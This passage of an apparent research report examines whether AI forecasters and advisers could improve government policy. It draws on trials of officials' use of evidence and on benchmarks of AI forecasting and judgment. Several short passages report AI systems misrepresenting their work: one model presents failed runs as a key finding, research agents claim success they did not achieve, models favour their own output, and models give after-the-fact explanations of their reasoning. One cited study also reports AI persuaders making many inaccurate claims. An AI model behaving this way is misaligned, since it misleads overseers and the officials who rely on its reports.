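The memo's main remedy is to have officials from bodies such as the National Security Council and the Defense Department help write the questions. It also recommends that the government review how forecasts affected decisions, which would provide the evidence that the first programmes never collected. But this plan depends on time and attention from the same busy people who ignored the earlier forecasts.

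### Which barriers AI could remove

The interviews give a rough idea of how much a better AI forecaster would help. Even if it had resolved every concern about accuracy, ease of use and transparency, at least 15 of the 25 interviewees would still have named a barrier, because that many mentioned bureaucratic politics. Greater accuracy alone would help especially little, since the agencies already had forecasts that seemed more accurate than their reports and didn't use them.

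AI would help more with explanation. American intelligence standards require analysts to say how confident they are in the evidence behind a probability. The Lowy Institute points out that a market can't do this, because nobody knows why each trader bought or sold. An AI forecaster could describe its evidence and say which new facts would change its estimate. This might satisfy some of the officials who seemed uninterested in probabilities but wanted reasons, provided the stated reasons were the ones that produced the forecast.

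An AI forecaster that is cheap to run could also make forecasts more relevant. Few people have permission to join a classified forecasting crowd, so it can take only a few questions, which somebody must choose in advance. With an AI system approved for secret material, officials could ask about the effects of each policy they were considering. Josh Rosenberg finds that this kind of forecast often helps them most. For example, learning that one policy would double the chance of a war may matter much more to an official than learning whether that chance is 20% or 40%.

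However, these forecasts are the hardest to check. If a government chooses sanctions over negotiations, nobody will find out whether the forecast for negotiations was right. A good record on ordinary questions would be some reason to trust the system on such choices, but officials who doubt its accuracy could reasonably ask for more evidence.

AI would change the political obstacles but not remove them. A prediction market needs analysts to take part, but a senior official could use an AI forecaster without their cooperation. It might also be cheap enough to try without a large budget or a powerful supporter. However, analysts who disliked a market that treated juniors as their equals may object even more to a machine that does part of their job. If an AI system gave an event a 30% chance and an analyst gave it 80%, the outcome would still make one of them look bad. Some office would also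 still have to take responsibility for the system, which none was willing to do for the market.

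## Experiments on whether officials act on evidence

A randomised experiment can show what officials would have done without the advice they received, which interviews and case histories can't. If researchers choose by lottery which officials receive evidence, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in their decisions probably comes from the evidence. Several teams have run such experiments on mayors, legislators and civil servants, and a few have given officials AI tools. Most of the decisions they studied were small and local.

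### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Some of the best evidence that officials act on research comes from Brazil, where mayors have wide powers over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities in total. The researchers recruited participants at conferences run by a non-partisan association of municipalities.

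The first experiment tested whether officials want evidence and believe it. The 764 participants, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a study of such a programme had found. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and 99% were willing to give up at least one. After seeing the result, they moved their estimates an average of a little over a third of the way towards the study's, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all.

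The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the gap was smaller than the difference in sample size justified. One American study had 38 times as many participants as another. A statistician who considered only sample size would have given it 38 times as much weight, relative to earlier beliefs, while the officials gave it about five times as much. They showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed their existing beliefs. But the experiment measured their beliefs only minutes after they saw the results, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

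The second experiment tested whether mayors would act on evidence. In late 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A local instructor presented studies showing that such letters work, and about 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached 81% of them. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group used the letters. A mayor's attendance at the session made a municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to use them.

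The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and attributed the difference to the mayors who attended. They did not compare attendees with mayors who stayed away, because the keener mayors might have sent letters anyway. An invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3), so inviting 100 mayors led about four more municipalities to use reminders. That is a good result for a short talk, but a small change in what governments do.

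The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Adoption was self-reported, but tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, so exaggeration by the mayors probably doesn't explain the result. More than a year later, mayors who had attended, and their tax staff, also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked equally well. If so, the mayors were trusting a respected source more than they were weighing evidence, and they might have followed bad advice just as readily.

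### American cities and their own experiments

Cities often don't adopt the changes they test, even though results from their own trials should be easy to use. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 67 departments in 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019. The Behavioral Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, had helped the departments test small changes to letters, emails and other messages. In 2021 the researchers asked each department whether it had used any of the tested versions since the trial. Departments had done so for 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

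| Type of trial | Trials | Adoptions | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Positive, statistically significant effect | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Change to an existing message | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| New message | 52 | 6 | 12% |

Departments were almost as likely to adopt a change that had failed as one that had worked. This surprised the 118 experts in a prediction survey, who had expected departments to adopt 47% of the changes with a clear benefit. The sample is small enough that good results could have raised adoption by 20 percentage points without the researchers detecting it. But the 55-point gap in adoption between existing and new messages is far too large to be chance.

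DellaVigna and colleagues think the main explanation is inertia. Suppose a city tests simpler wording in its annual tax letter. The new wording is already in the template, so it will probably go out again next year. If the city instead tests an additional letter, somebody has to remember to send it again and find time to do it. In a 2022 version of the paper, DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so the cost of an additional letter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

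The researchers did not randomly assign trials to existing or new messages, so the two kinds may have differed in other ways. For example, departments may care more about the messages they already send. Losing staff may also matter. Departments adopted 33% of the changes when the employee who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% when that person had left, though this difference could be due to chance.

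The changes the cities adopted gave them about a third of the benefit they would have gained by adopting every change that worked in their own research.

### Why both results can be true

Research changed policy in Brazil and hardly mattered in the United States, but the two studies measured different things. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had heard about the research with mayors who had not, whereas the American departments had all taken part in the trials and so had access to the evidence. The Brazilian result suggests that some mayors had not acted because they didn't know about the research. The American result suggests that officials often don't use evidence even when they have it.

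Most of the informed Brazilian mayors didn't act either. If 68% of the municipalities whose mayors attended the session would otherwise have had no reminders, as in the uninvited group, then the session changed the outcome in about 15% of that 68% (10.3 ÷ 68.3). American departments adopted 12% of new messages. The studies differ too much for this similarity to mean much, but the Brazilian mayors don't seem to have been much more responsive than the American officials.

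The Brazilian field experiment also couldn't show whether good evidence persuades mayors more than poor evidence, because everyone who attended heard that the letters worked. The American study could test this, and found little sign that good evidence was more persuasive. In the first Brazilian experiment, the quality of a study did affect what officials believed, so better evidence may change officials' beliefs more than their actions.

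These results give some support to advocates of AI for judgment. An AI adviser could tell many leaders about a useful policy they hadn't considered, as the instructor did for the mayors. The results give much less reason to expect stronger evidence to move officials who already know about a policy. They also suggest that AI advice will have more effect if it changes something an institution already does. For example, a regulator could add an AI forecast to a risk assessment its staff must already write, instead of creating a separate report.

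### What officials look for in a study

In November 2025, the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, surveyed 1,713 local policymakers in the United States for *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026). Each policymaker saw four pairs of imaginary programmes, with aims such as reducing evictions, and said which programme in each pair they would recommend. A table described each programme's results, cost, political support and a dozen other features, which the researchers varied at random so they could measure how much each feature affected the choice.

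Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable rather than unfavourable political conditions added 8.9 points, low rather than high cost added 5.7, and being able to use existing processes added 5.4. The quality of the research hardly mattered. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group added only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and increasing the number of people studied from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2.

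Officials also assumed that programmes with large effects had better research behind them, even when the research was the same. How the table presented a large effect made a difference of more than 10 points. If a programme cuts the eviction rate from 6% to 3%, its supporters can call this a fall of three percentage points or of 50%, and officials responded more strongly to the second kind of figure. An AI assistant could help by presenting every result in the same form and warning readers about weak methods, but a company with something to sell could use the same technology to find the most flattering presentation.

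The strong response to large effects is hard to reconcile with the finding that the size of the effect did not predict adoption when American cities ran their own trials. One explanation is that recommending an imaginary programme takes no work, so inertia doesn't prevent it. Another is that the cities tested only minor changes to messages, which may rarely have had effects large enough to persuade officials.

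Spohn and colleagues also used an AI model to examine nearly 16,000 research documents and found that the documents often omit what officials want to know. About 88% described the evaluation method, but only about 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% discussed the political context. AI could supply some of this missing information for a particular city, which would help address Newport's complaint that forecasters answer the wrong questions.

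The survey is a better guide to what officials consider important than to what they do. Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed responded, so those who did may be unusually interested in evidence. Almost three-quarters of respondents were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 2.5% held elected office.

### Unwelcome evidence

Elected politicians may have more reason than civil servants to resist inconvenient facts. In randomised survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) found that prior attitudes biased how the politicians interpreted information. A politician who favours private schools might, for example, misread figures that show a public school doing better. Providing more evidence made prior attitudes matter more, although the researchers had expected that enough evidence would overcome the bias.

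This result is a problem for the plan to improve decisions with AI, because more evidence is the easiest thing for AI to provide. If a question has already divided politicians, ten good analyses might do less to settle it than one. The Brazilian officials showed no such bias, perhaps because they were estimating how well a children's programme works, and few politicians have staked their reputations on that question. AI policy resembled the Brazilian case while few politicians had firm views on it, but it will resemble the Danish one more if the parties take opposing sides. That would support Finnveden's argument for agreeing early on sources of analysis.

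Officials can also accept a disappointing result and then want fewer experiments. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) began with a large field experiment showing that a widely used programme did not work. Policymakers who saw the result had been too optimistic about the programme. They corrected their views but then showed less demand for experiments. Members of the American public who saw the same result still supported experiments, though they lost some trust in the institutions that had run the programme. So officials may have had good reason to fear that an honest test would embarrass them. Explaining the value of unexpected findings restored part of the public's trust, which suggests one way to make honest tests less risky for officials.

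An AI adviser that often reported failures could lose its users in the same way, even if they believed every report. Siegel's managers also avoided embarrassing forecasts, but Briscese and List's policymakers did change their minds, so measuring only their beliefs would have made the evidence look successful.

Training can increase the demand for evidence. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) surveyed 3,521 local politicians and identified two obstacles. Politicians did not know how to judge and apply evidence, and they had political incentives to ignore it. The researchers then tested a two-hour course with about 150 politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each politician to this course or to one of the same length on citizens' assemblies. None of the politicians knew in advance which course they would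 get, so the two groups should have been equally keen to learn.

The course on evidence improved the politicians' understanding of statistics and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints continued to affect how they used it. The public summary doesn't give the size of the effects. The researchers also registered the trial only after completing it, so outsiders can't check whether they reported the outcomes they originally planned to measure.

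Personal contact with researchers may achieve more than a course. Crowley and colleagues, in *Lawmakers use of scientific evidence can be improved*, tested a programme that connected researchers with members of the US Congress and their staff. The programme changed how much policymakers valued science and led to legislation that appeared to include more research evidence. This is encouraging because Congress is far more powerful and divided than a Brazilian town hall. However, some of the evidence may have been used symbolically, in bills whose sponsors had already made up their minds.

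### Trials of AI tools

The advocates' plan needs a trial that gives some policymakers an AI adviser and then compares their policies with those of a control group. A trial in Sri Lanka comes close. It gives officials who write or review policy papers access to an AI platform that searches government documents and evaluations from international development organisations, summarises them in a chat and shows the source of each finding. The trial's registration, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026), describes whether AI helps policymakers use evidence as an untested question.

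The researchers planned to study 60 officials but raised the number to 94 in August 2026. Half will have access to the platform. The registered plan was for access to begin in September 2026 and last about a year, so the trial should now be under way, with no results until late 2027 at the earliest. The team will ask the officials about their attitudes and habits and record how much they use the platform. It had also intended to check whether the officials' policy documents used more research, but the August plan no longer includes this. A good result would show that officials liked the platform and used it, but not that it changed any policy. With 94 people, the trial could also easily miss a small benefit.

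The People Lab is developing a similar tool called PolicyBot, which would answer policy questions and coach officials on how far to trust the evidence. According to its *How can we leverage LLM chatbots to support policymakers*, the lab expected to begin studies in the summer and autumn of 2026. The studies will examine how policymakers use the tool and whether it affects their trust in or demand for evidence.

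The finished trials of AI in government concern routine casework. The largest, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani laws and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The first group used the chatbot about four times as much as the second.

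Courts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, about 1,850 more a year (6.3%) in a district with a typical share of them. Appeals fell slightly, so the judges don't seem to have gained speed by making worse decisions. But the researchers had case figures only for whole districts, which makes this result less certain than the finding about how much individual judges used the chatbot. Judges mostly asked the chatbot to explain legal concepts and help with drafting. The training steered them towards tasks such as improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to check. Strategic advice is also hard to check, so success with drafting doesn't show that AI would help with strategy.

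Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a less encouraging trial in Colorado in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. They built a tool to help officials decide claims for unemployment benefits by suggesting follow-up questions for workers and their former employers. Officials who used it did no better than a control group working on the same cases without AI, and were no faster. Yet they rated the tool highly and wrote much better questions than those in past cases, which would make it a success by the usual standards for buying software. The improvement over past cases may have come from officials working more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

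Without the control group, Colorado might have credited AI with an improvement it did not cause. The same could easily happen with an AI adviser for ministers, since ministers may like it and their staff's papers may improve for other reasons. The Sri Lankan trial has a control group, but it relies heavily on what officials say about their own work, and the Colorado officials' praise was a poor guide to whether the tool helped.

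Other caseworkers have benefited more. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial in which an AI chatbot improved benefits caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, however, use tended to decline, and caseworkers needed continuing support from their organisations. This fits the American finding that new practices fade when nobody maintains them.

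Newer AI might produce better results. JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4 models, and the Colorado team had to use open models that the agency could run on its own secure system. Models available in late 2026 are much more capable. But better models alone would not give a caseworker a reason to keep using a tool or a politician a reason to want bad news.

### From reminder letters to slowing AI

Brazilian reminder letters are about as easy a test as there could be of whether officials act on evidence. The letters are cheap and bring in money, and Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for their simplicity. A mayor can start sending them without anyone else's agreement, can stop if they don't work, and loses nothing if the next town doesn't send them.

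A government that slowed AI development might give up large economic gains and anger powerful companies. It might also fear that a rival would use the time to overtake it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader adopts a policy only when its expected benefit exceeds its drawbacks. If the drawbacks of sending letters total 1 and evidence raises the expected benefit from 0.5 to 2, the leader sends them. If the drawbacks of a slowdown total 100 and evidence raises the expected benefit from 50 to 90, the leader's estimate has risen much more, but the policy stays the same.

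The evidence would also be different. The mayors heard about experiments in which other governments had sent letters and collected more tax. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a worldwide slowdown, so leaders would have to rely on forecasts and arguments about something that has never happened. Such evidence is easier to dismiss, especially for people who would lose money by believing it.

But small policies may also make officials look less responsive to evidence than they would be on large ones. Inertia was the leading explanation for what American cities did, and a letter is easy to forget. A president deciding whether to stop a dangerous AI project would not forget about it. Leaders give important decisions more time, staff and attention, which could make good advice more valuable. The experiments can't show whether this advantage would outweigh the stronger incentives to ignore the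 advice.

Studying higher-ranking officials would help a little. In *BRIDGE Trial*, Arinaitwe Makaaru (2026) registered an experiment with senior officials in Uganda that will vary how researchers frame evidence and who delivers it. However, a decision to slow down AI differs from a decision to send a reminder letter in more than the seniority of the officials who make it.

Researchers could study local policies on which cities compete, such as tax breaks to attract companies. A mayor might accept evidence that these tax breaks waste money and still offer them, for fear of losing an employer to a neighbouring city. An experiment could give some mayors only the evidence, and others the evidence and a way to make a binding agreement with their neighbours. If the evidence alone changed policy, that would strengthen the case for AI advisers. If mayors acted only when they could also make an agreement,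 coordination tools would look more valuable than better advice.

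## How good AI systems are at forecasting and strategic judgment

Even a leader who is willing to listen and free to act needs good advice. The case for AI advisers depends on whether AI can supply judgment as well as knowledge. Judgment combines several abilities, and researchers can test some of them much better than others.

| Part of judgment | How researchers can test it | What the test misses |
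|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Score the probabilities once the events have happened | Distant events, and the effects of policies nobody tried |
| Choosing questions | Have experts compare a model's choices with a person's | Important questions the experts overlook too |
| Weighing evidence | Grade realistic research tasks by hand | Mistakes the graders can't see |
| Knowing one's limits | Compare stated confidence with accuracy | Problems that have no correct answer |
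| Moral and philosophical reasoning | Check for consistency, or have people rate the reasoning | Whether the conclusions are right |

### Forecasting against the best people

AI has made its clearest progress in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests systems on events that haven't happened yet, so none can have read the answers. It generates some questions automatically from published statistics, such as share prices. It takes others from prediction markets and similar platforms, and these often concern one-off events that call for more judgment.

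In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already matched superforecasters on the statistical questions in May. Cassi's system had now also become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for recent news. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and chooses the final probability.

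Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes such comparisons. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8. Cassi erased that lead within three months. The objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* has held up better. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how well they would do on today's questions. The institute accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable every month, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

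The market questions are also a problem, because ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August and found that none had demonstrably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the best of them. This matters for strategic advice because a government considering something new usually has no market price to copy.

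Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids both problems by giving people and AI systems the same new questions and hiding the people's forecasts from the AI. In early 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions about events due within about five months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the bots were less accurate. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in early 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives their summer score as −0.26. Both 2026 gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

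In early 2026 the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but better on questions with a numerical answer (+3.47). These figures come from few questions, so the pattern may not last. When compared individually, the best professionals remain ahead of the best bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in early 2026, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

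So by late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. Nobody has comparable evidence about longer forecasts, and it will be slow to arrive. The margin of error on the early 2026 score was about 3.6 points either way. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so to distinguish a true gap of 1.25 points from zero, Metaculus would need about:

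99 × (3.62 ÷ 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

Metaculus could ask that many short-term questions in a few years. It would have to wait ten years for answers to questions about events that far away, and by then people will have made many of the most important decisions about AI.

### The forecasts that decisions need

Conditional questions ask what will happen if, for example, a government adopts a certain policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he consulted think AI has improved since then but remains behind top superforecasters.

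Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or mild. If it is dangerous, the chance of a serious accident is 40% without regulation and 30% with it. If it is mild, the chances are 10% and 5%. Regulation therefore helps in both cases. But governments regulate 80% of the time when AI is dangerous and only 20% of the time when it is mild, so the chances of an accident are:

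- with regulation: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
- without regulation: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

If governments tend to regulate when the danger is greater, a perfect forecaster would report that accidents are more likely with regulation, and a minister could wrongly conclude that regulation causes accidents. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares regulating with not regulating at the same level of danger. An AI system could try to produce one by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, which would be too much work for a human team. At least one company already offers something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

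Nobody can see the results of a policy that a country rejected, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. The results should show whether AI can tell causes from coincidences when the rules are fixed, though governments rarely face fixed rules.

Forecasts of AI itself have been unusually poor. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did. So an AI adviser with an excellent general record could still underestimate how soon leaders must act on AI, the subject on which the advocates most want its help.

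### Choosing questions and weighing evidence

Unlike forecasters, who answer questions someone else has written, strategists have to decide what to ask. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did but mostly failed to choose better questions. He is a demanding standard, and few government advisers would beat him either. But the gap suggests that AI is better at carrying out an analysis than at deciding which analysis is worth doing.

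Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it expects of its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in so much that the picture communicated little, while a human designer drew a simple chart.

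In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Although the data were real, an official who read only the conclusion would have been misled about the models' abilities.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including the two that lead its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also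 preferred their own output to better work by people.

More capable models may still favor their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could increase it. A government could therefore make a mistake by asking the same AI system to write several strategies and choose the best, or to compare a plan it wrote with one from the civil service.

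Epoch's staff wrote the tasks and graded the answers, and a model might do better by another organisation's standards. But an error in judgment on such tasks can easily end up in policy. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which experts followed an AI agent's randomly chosen preference on 86% of their analytical decisions.

### Monitoring one's own reasoning

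Johnson and colleagues think AI's weakest point is metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own reasoning. A wise adviser has to notice missing information and check whether a plan makes sense. For example, a political consultant might imagine that the candidate has already lost and work out what went wrong, which gives the consultant a reason to distrust a plan that had looked convincing.

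Language models have some metacognition. They can sort mathematical problems by the method each requires and, on easier problems, can tell whether a step was in the right direction. But ordinary training rewards a model's final answer rather than the reasoning behind it. A model can therefore learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning what made them wise, and may fail in new situations. Models can also make up explanations of their reasoning after the fact. A minister who asked why an AI adviser favoured a treaty might get a persuasive reason that played no part in the recommendation.

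Results from 2026 support part of this view. In forecasting, at least, AI systems now seem to gauge their uncertainty about as well as the best people do. Overconfident forecasters lose points when they are wrong, so a system can't match the best people unless it gauges its uncertainty fairly well. Systems such as Cassi's may owe some of this ability to software that combines several models, but an official would use the complete system.

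An AI system that estimates the odds of an election well can still be poor at judging whether its own work has succeeded, as GPT-6 Astra's experiment showed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

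Johnson and colleagues want tests of AI to go beyond questions with right answers. They suggest adapting exercises that psychologists use to measure wisdom in people. A model would read a detailed dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and human raters would score its reasoning. They don't think such a test could replace experience, so they want people to introduce AI into real decisions gradually.

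### Can AI advice correct human biases?

An adviser can also help by catching other people's mistakes, even if it makes some of its own. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, a study from August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team randomly divided 3,793 British and American adults into four groups. The first had no AI. The second could choose to open a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to see its advice before answering. The fourth had a version that asked questions to make people reflect and did not give answers.

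Each person faced four problems, each designed to provoke a well-known bias. In the sunk-cost problem, for example, a club had paid for a hotel meeting room and was then offered a better one free at a library. The library is the better choice however much the club has already spent, but many people kept the hotel when the club had paid $300 rather than $30.

| Bias | Measure of its size | No AI | Advice displayed |
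|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Increase in people keeping the hotel after paying more | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Increase in people choosing a worse route after one unlucky trip on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Change in the typical estimate of daily US births after seeing a large random number instead of a small one | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Decoy effect | Fall in people choosing a cheap subscription after a useless third option appeared | 10 points | 30 points |

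The advice greatly reduced three of the biases and tripled the fourth. In the decoy problem, the chatbot correctly identified that the useless option pushes people towards an expensive subscription, but then recommended that subscription as the logical choice. This is a good example of the weakness that Johnson and colleagues describe.

The improvements are also weaker evidence of judgment than they look, because these problems have known answers. A chatbot that knows that about 9,900 babies are born in the United States each day can prevent anchoring by supplying the number. The sunk-cost and taxi problems have textbook answers. A government deciding whether to abandon an expensive weapons programme also faces a sunk cost, but nobody can tell it for certain that the alternative is better.

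Using the chatbot did not teach people to avoid the biases on their own. When BIT took it away and set similar problems about gym membership and a cinema ticket, those who had used it did no better than the others. The version that encouraged reflection had little effect on the biases even while people were using it, though it might have been expected to teach more.

More people also gave up when they had to wait for the chatbot. About 94% of the group without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to see its advice and 65% of those with the reflective version. Those who stayed may have been more patient, or better at such problems. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, these dropouts could greatly shrink or even reverse some of the effects.

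BIT also asked whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Without AI, 85% would switch a runaway train onto a track where it would kill one person, but the share who would push a man in front of the train was about 71 points lower. The reflective chatbot narrowed this gap by about 14 points. People who used it were more consistent, but that doesn't show they were wiser, because there are serious moral reasons to treat the two cases differently. Researchers have the same problem whenever they test AI on ethics, because they can check whether a system contradicts itself but have no set of correct answers to grade it against.

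### Will judgment catch up?

AI systems learn fastest when somebody can score their work quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to correct faults, such as deception, that existing tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. So AI can choose promising research directions without human guidance if it can quickly find out which ones work.

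Strategic advice seldom gets quick feedback, because its results arrive slowly and people often disagree about whether they were good. If AI needs quick scores to improve, its strategic judgment will lag behind its technical ability. Quick feedback isn't always enough, though. Owen and Bye's agents could run experiments too, and they still fell short.

Others expect general progress in AI to improve judgment as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that AI was about a year behind superforecasters and would catch up in November 2026. AI probably caught up by July. Specialised systems lead, but Alexander thinks ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them, so much of the improvement seems to come from general progress in models.

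de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes changing his mind for a similar reason. In 2025 he thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed to have few insights of their own. Their success with open mathematical problems persuaded him otherwise. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the tournament results support him. Hall and Myers also mention analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

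The evidence supports the optimists on short forecasts and is mixed on research. Two models with nearly equal capability scores finished 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks, which should not have happened if general progress had the same effect on every kind of judgment. Something else about how companies train their models must also matter, and people who want to improve AI's judgment can work on that.

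### Consequences for the bottleneck claim

If general AI progress also improves judgment, deliberate work on AI advisers will mostly make them arrive sooner. Alexander's estimate suggests that specialised work on forecasting has brought progress forward by about six months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought a few months could be decisive, but only if an important decision falls in that period. After that, anyone could get good advice from an ordinary chatbot, and the bottleneck would be whatever stops people from using it.

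If AI judgment lags behind other AI capabilities, deliberate work to improve it could bring progress forward by much more, particularly in choosing questions and noticing failures. But the world might also face its most dangerous decisions with AI that can build almost anything and still can't advise well on what is worth building. Advocates would then have a stronger case for funding the work now, but less reason to expect it to succeed in time.

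Forecasting will soon test the advocates' claim. Until recently, a government had to spend thousands of dollars and wait weeks for forecasts from a team of superforecasters. AI now produces comparable forecasts cheaply and almost immediately. If a lack of accurate short-term forecasts was holding institutions back, their decisions should start to improve within a few years, and if they don't, that will support the sceptics.

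## How a non-expert can tell whether AI strategic advice is sound

A minister can now get short-term forecasts from AI that are about as good as those of the best human teams, but many other AI systems give much worse advice in equally confident prose. If the minister can't tell which advice is sound, better AI will improve the government's decisions only by luck.

Plato asked how an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied a modern version in which two experts disagree and a novice must decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on, and no time to become an expert. Goldman listed five things the novice can examine: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thought the novice's position was often daunting but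 not hopeless. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that novices can't settle the question for themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give them better-justified beliefs.

### Arguments that persuade

A novice can sometimes judge an argument directly, by checking that its premises are true and support its conclusion. But many of the premises are usually what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. The novice then has to judge how well the experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned against giving much credit for speed and polish, because a well-coached witness has both. The warning also applies to language models, which are quick and polished on almost every subject, including those they know little about.

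In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models instructed to change their minds. The models persuaded best when they packed the conversation with facts and evidence, but this often made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o argued this way, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other approaches. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across the whole study.

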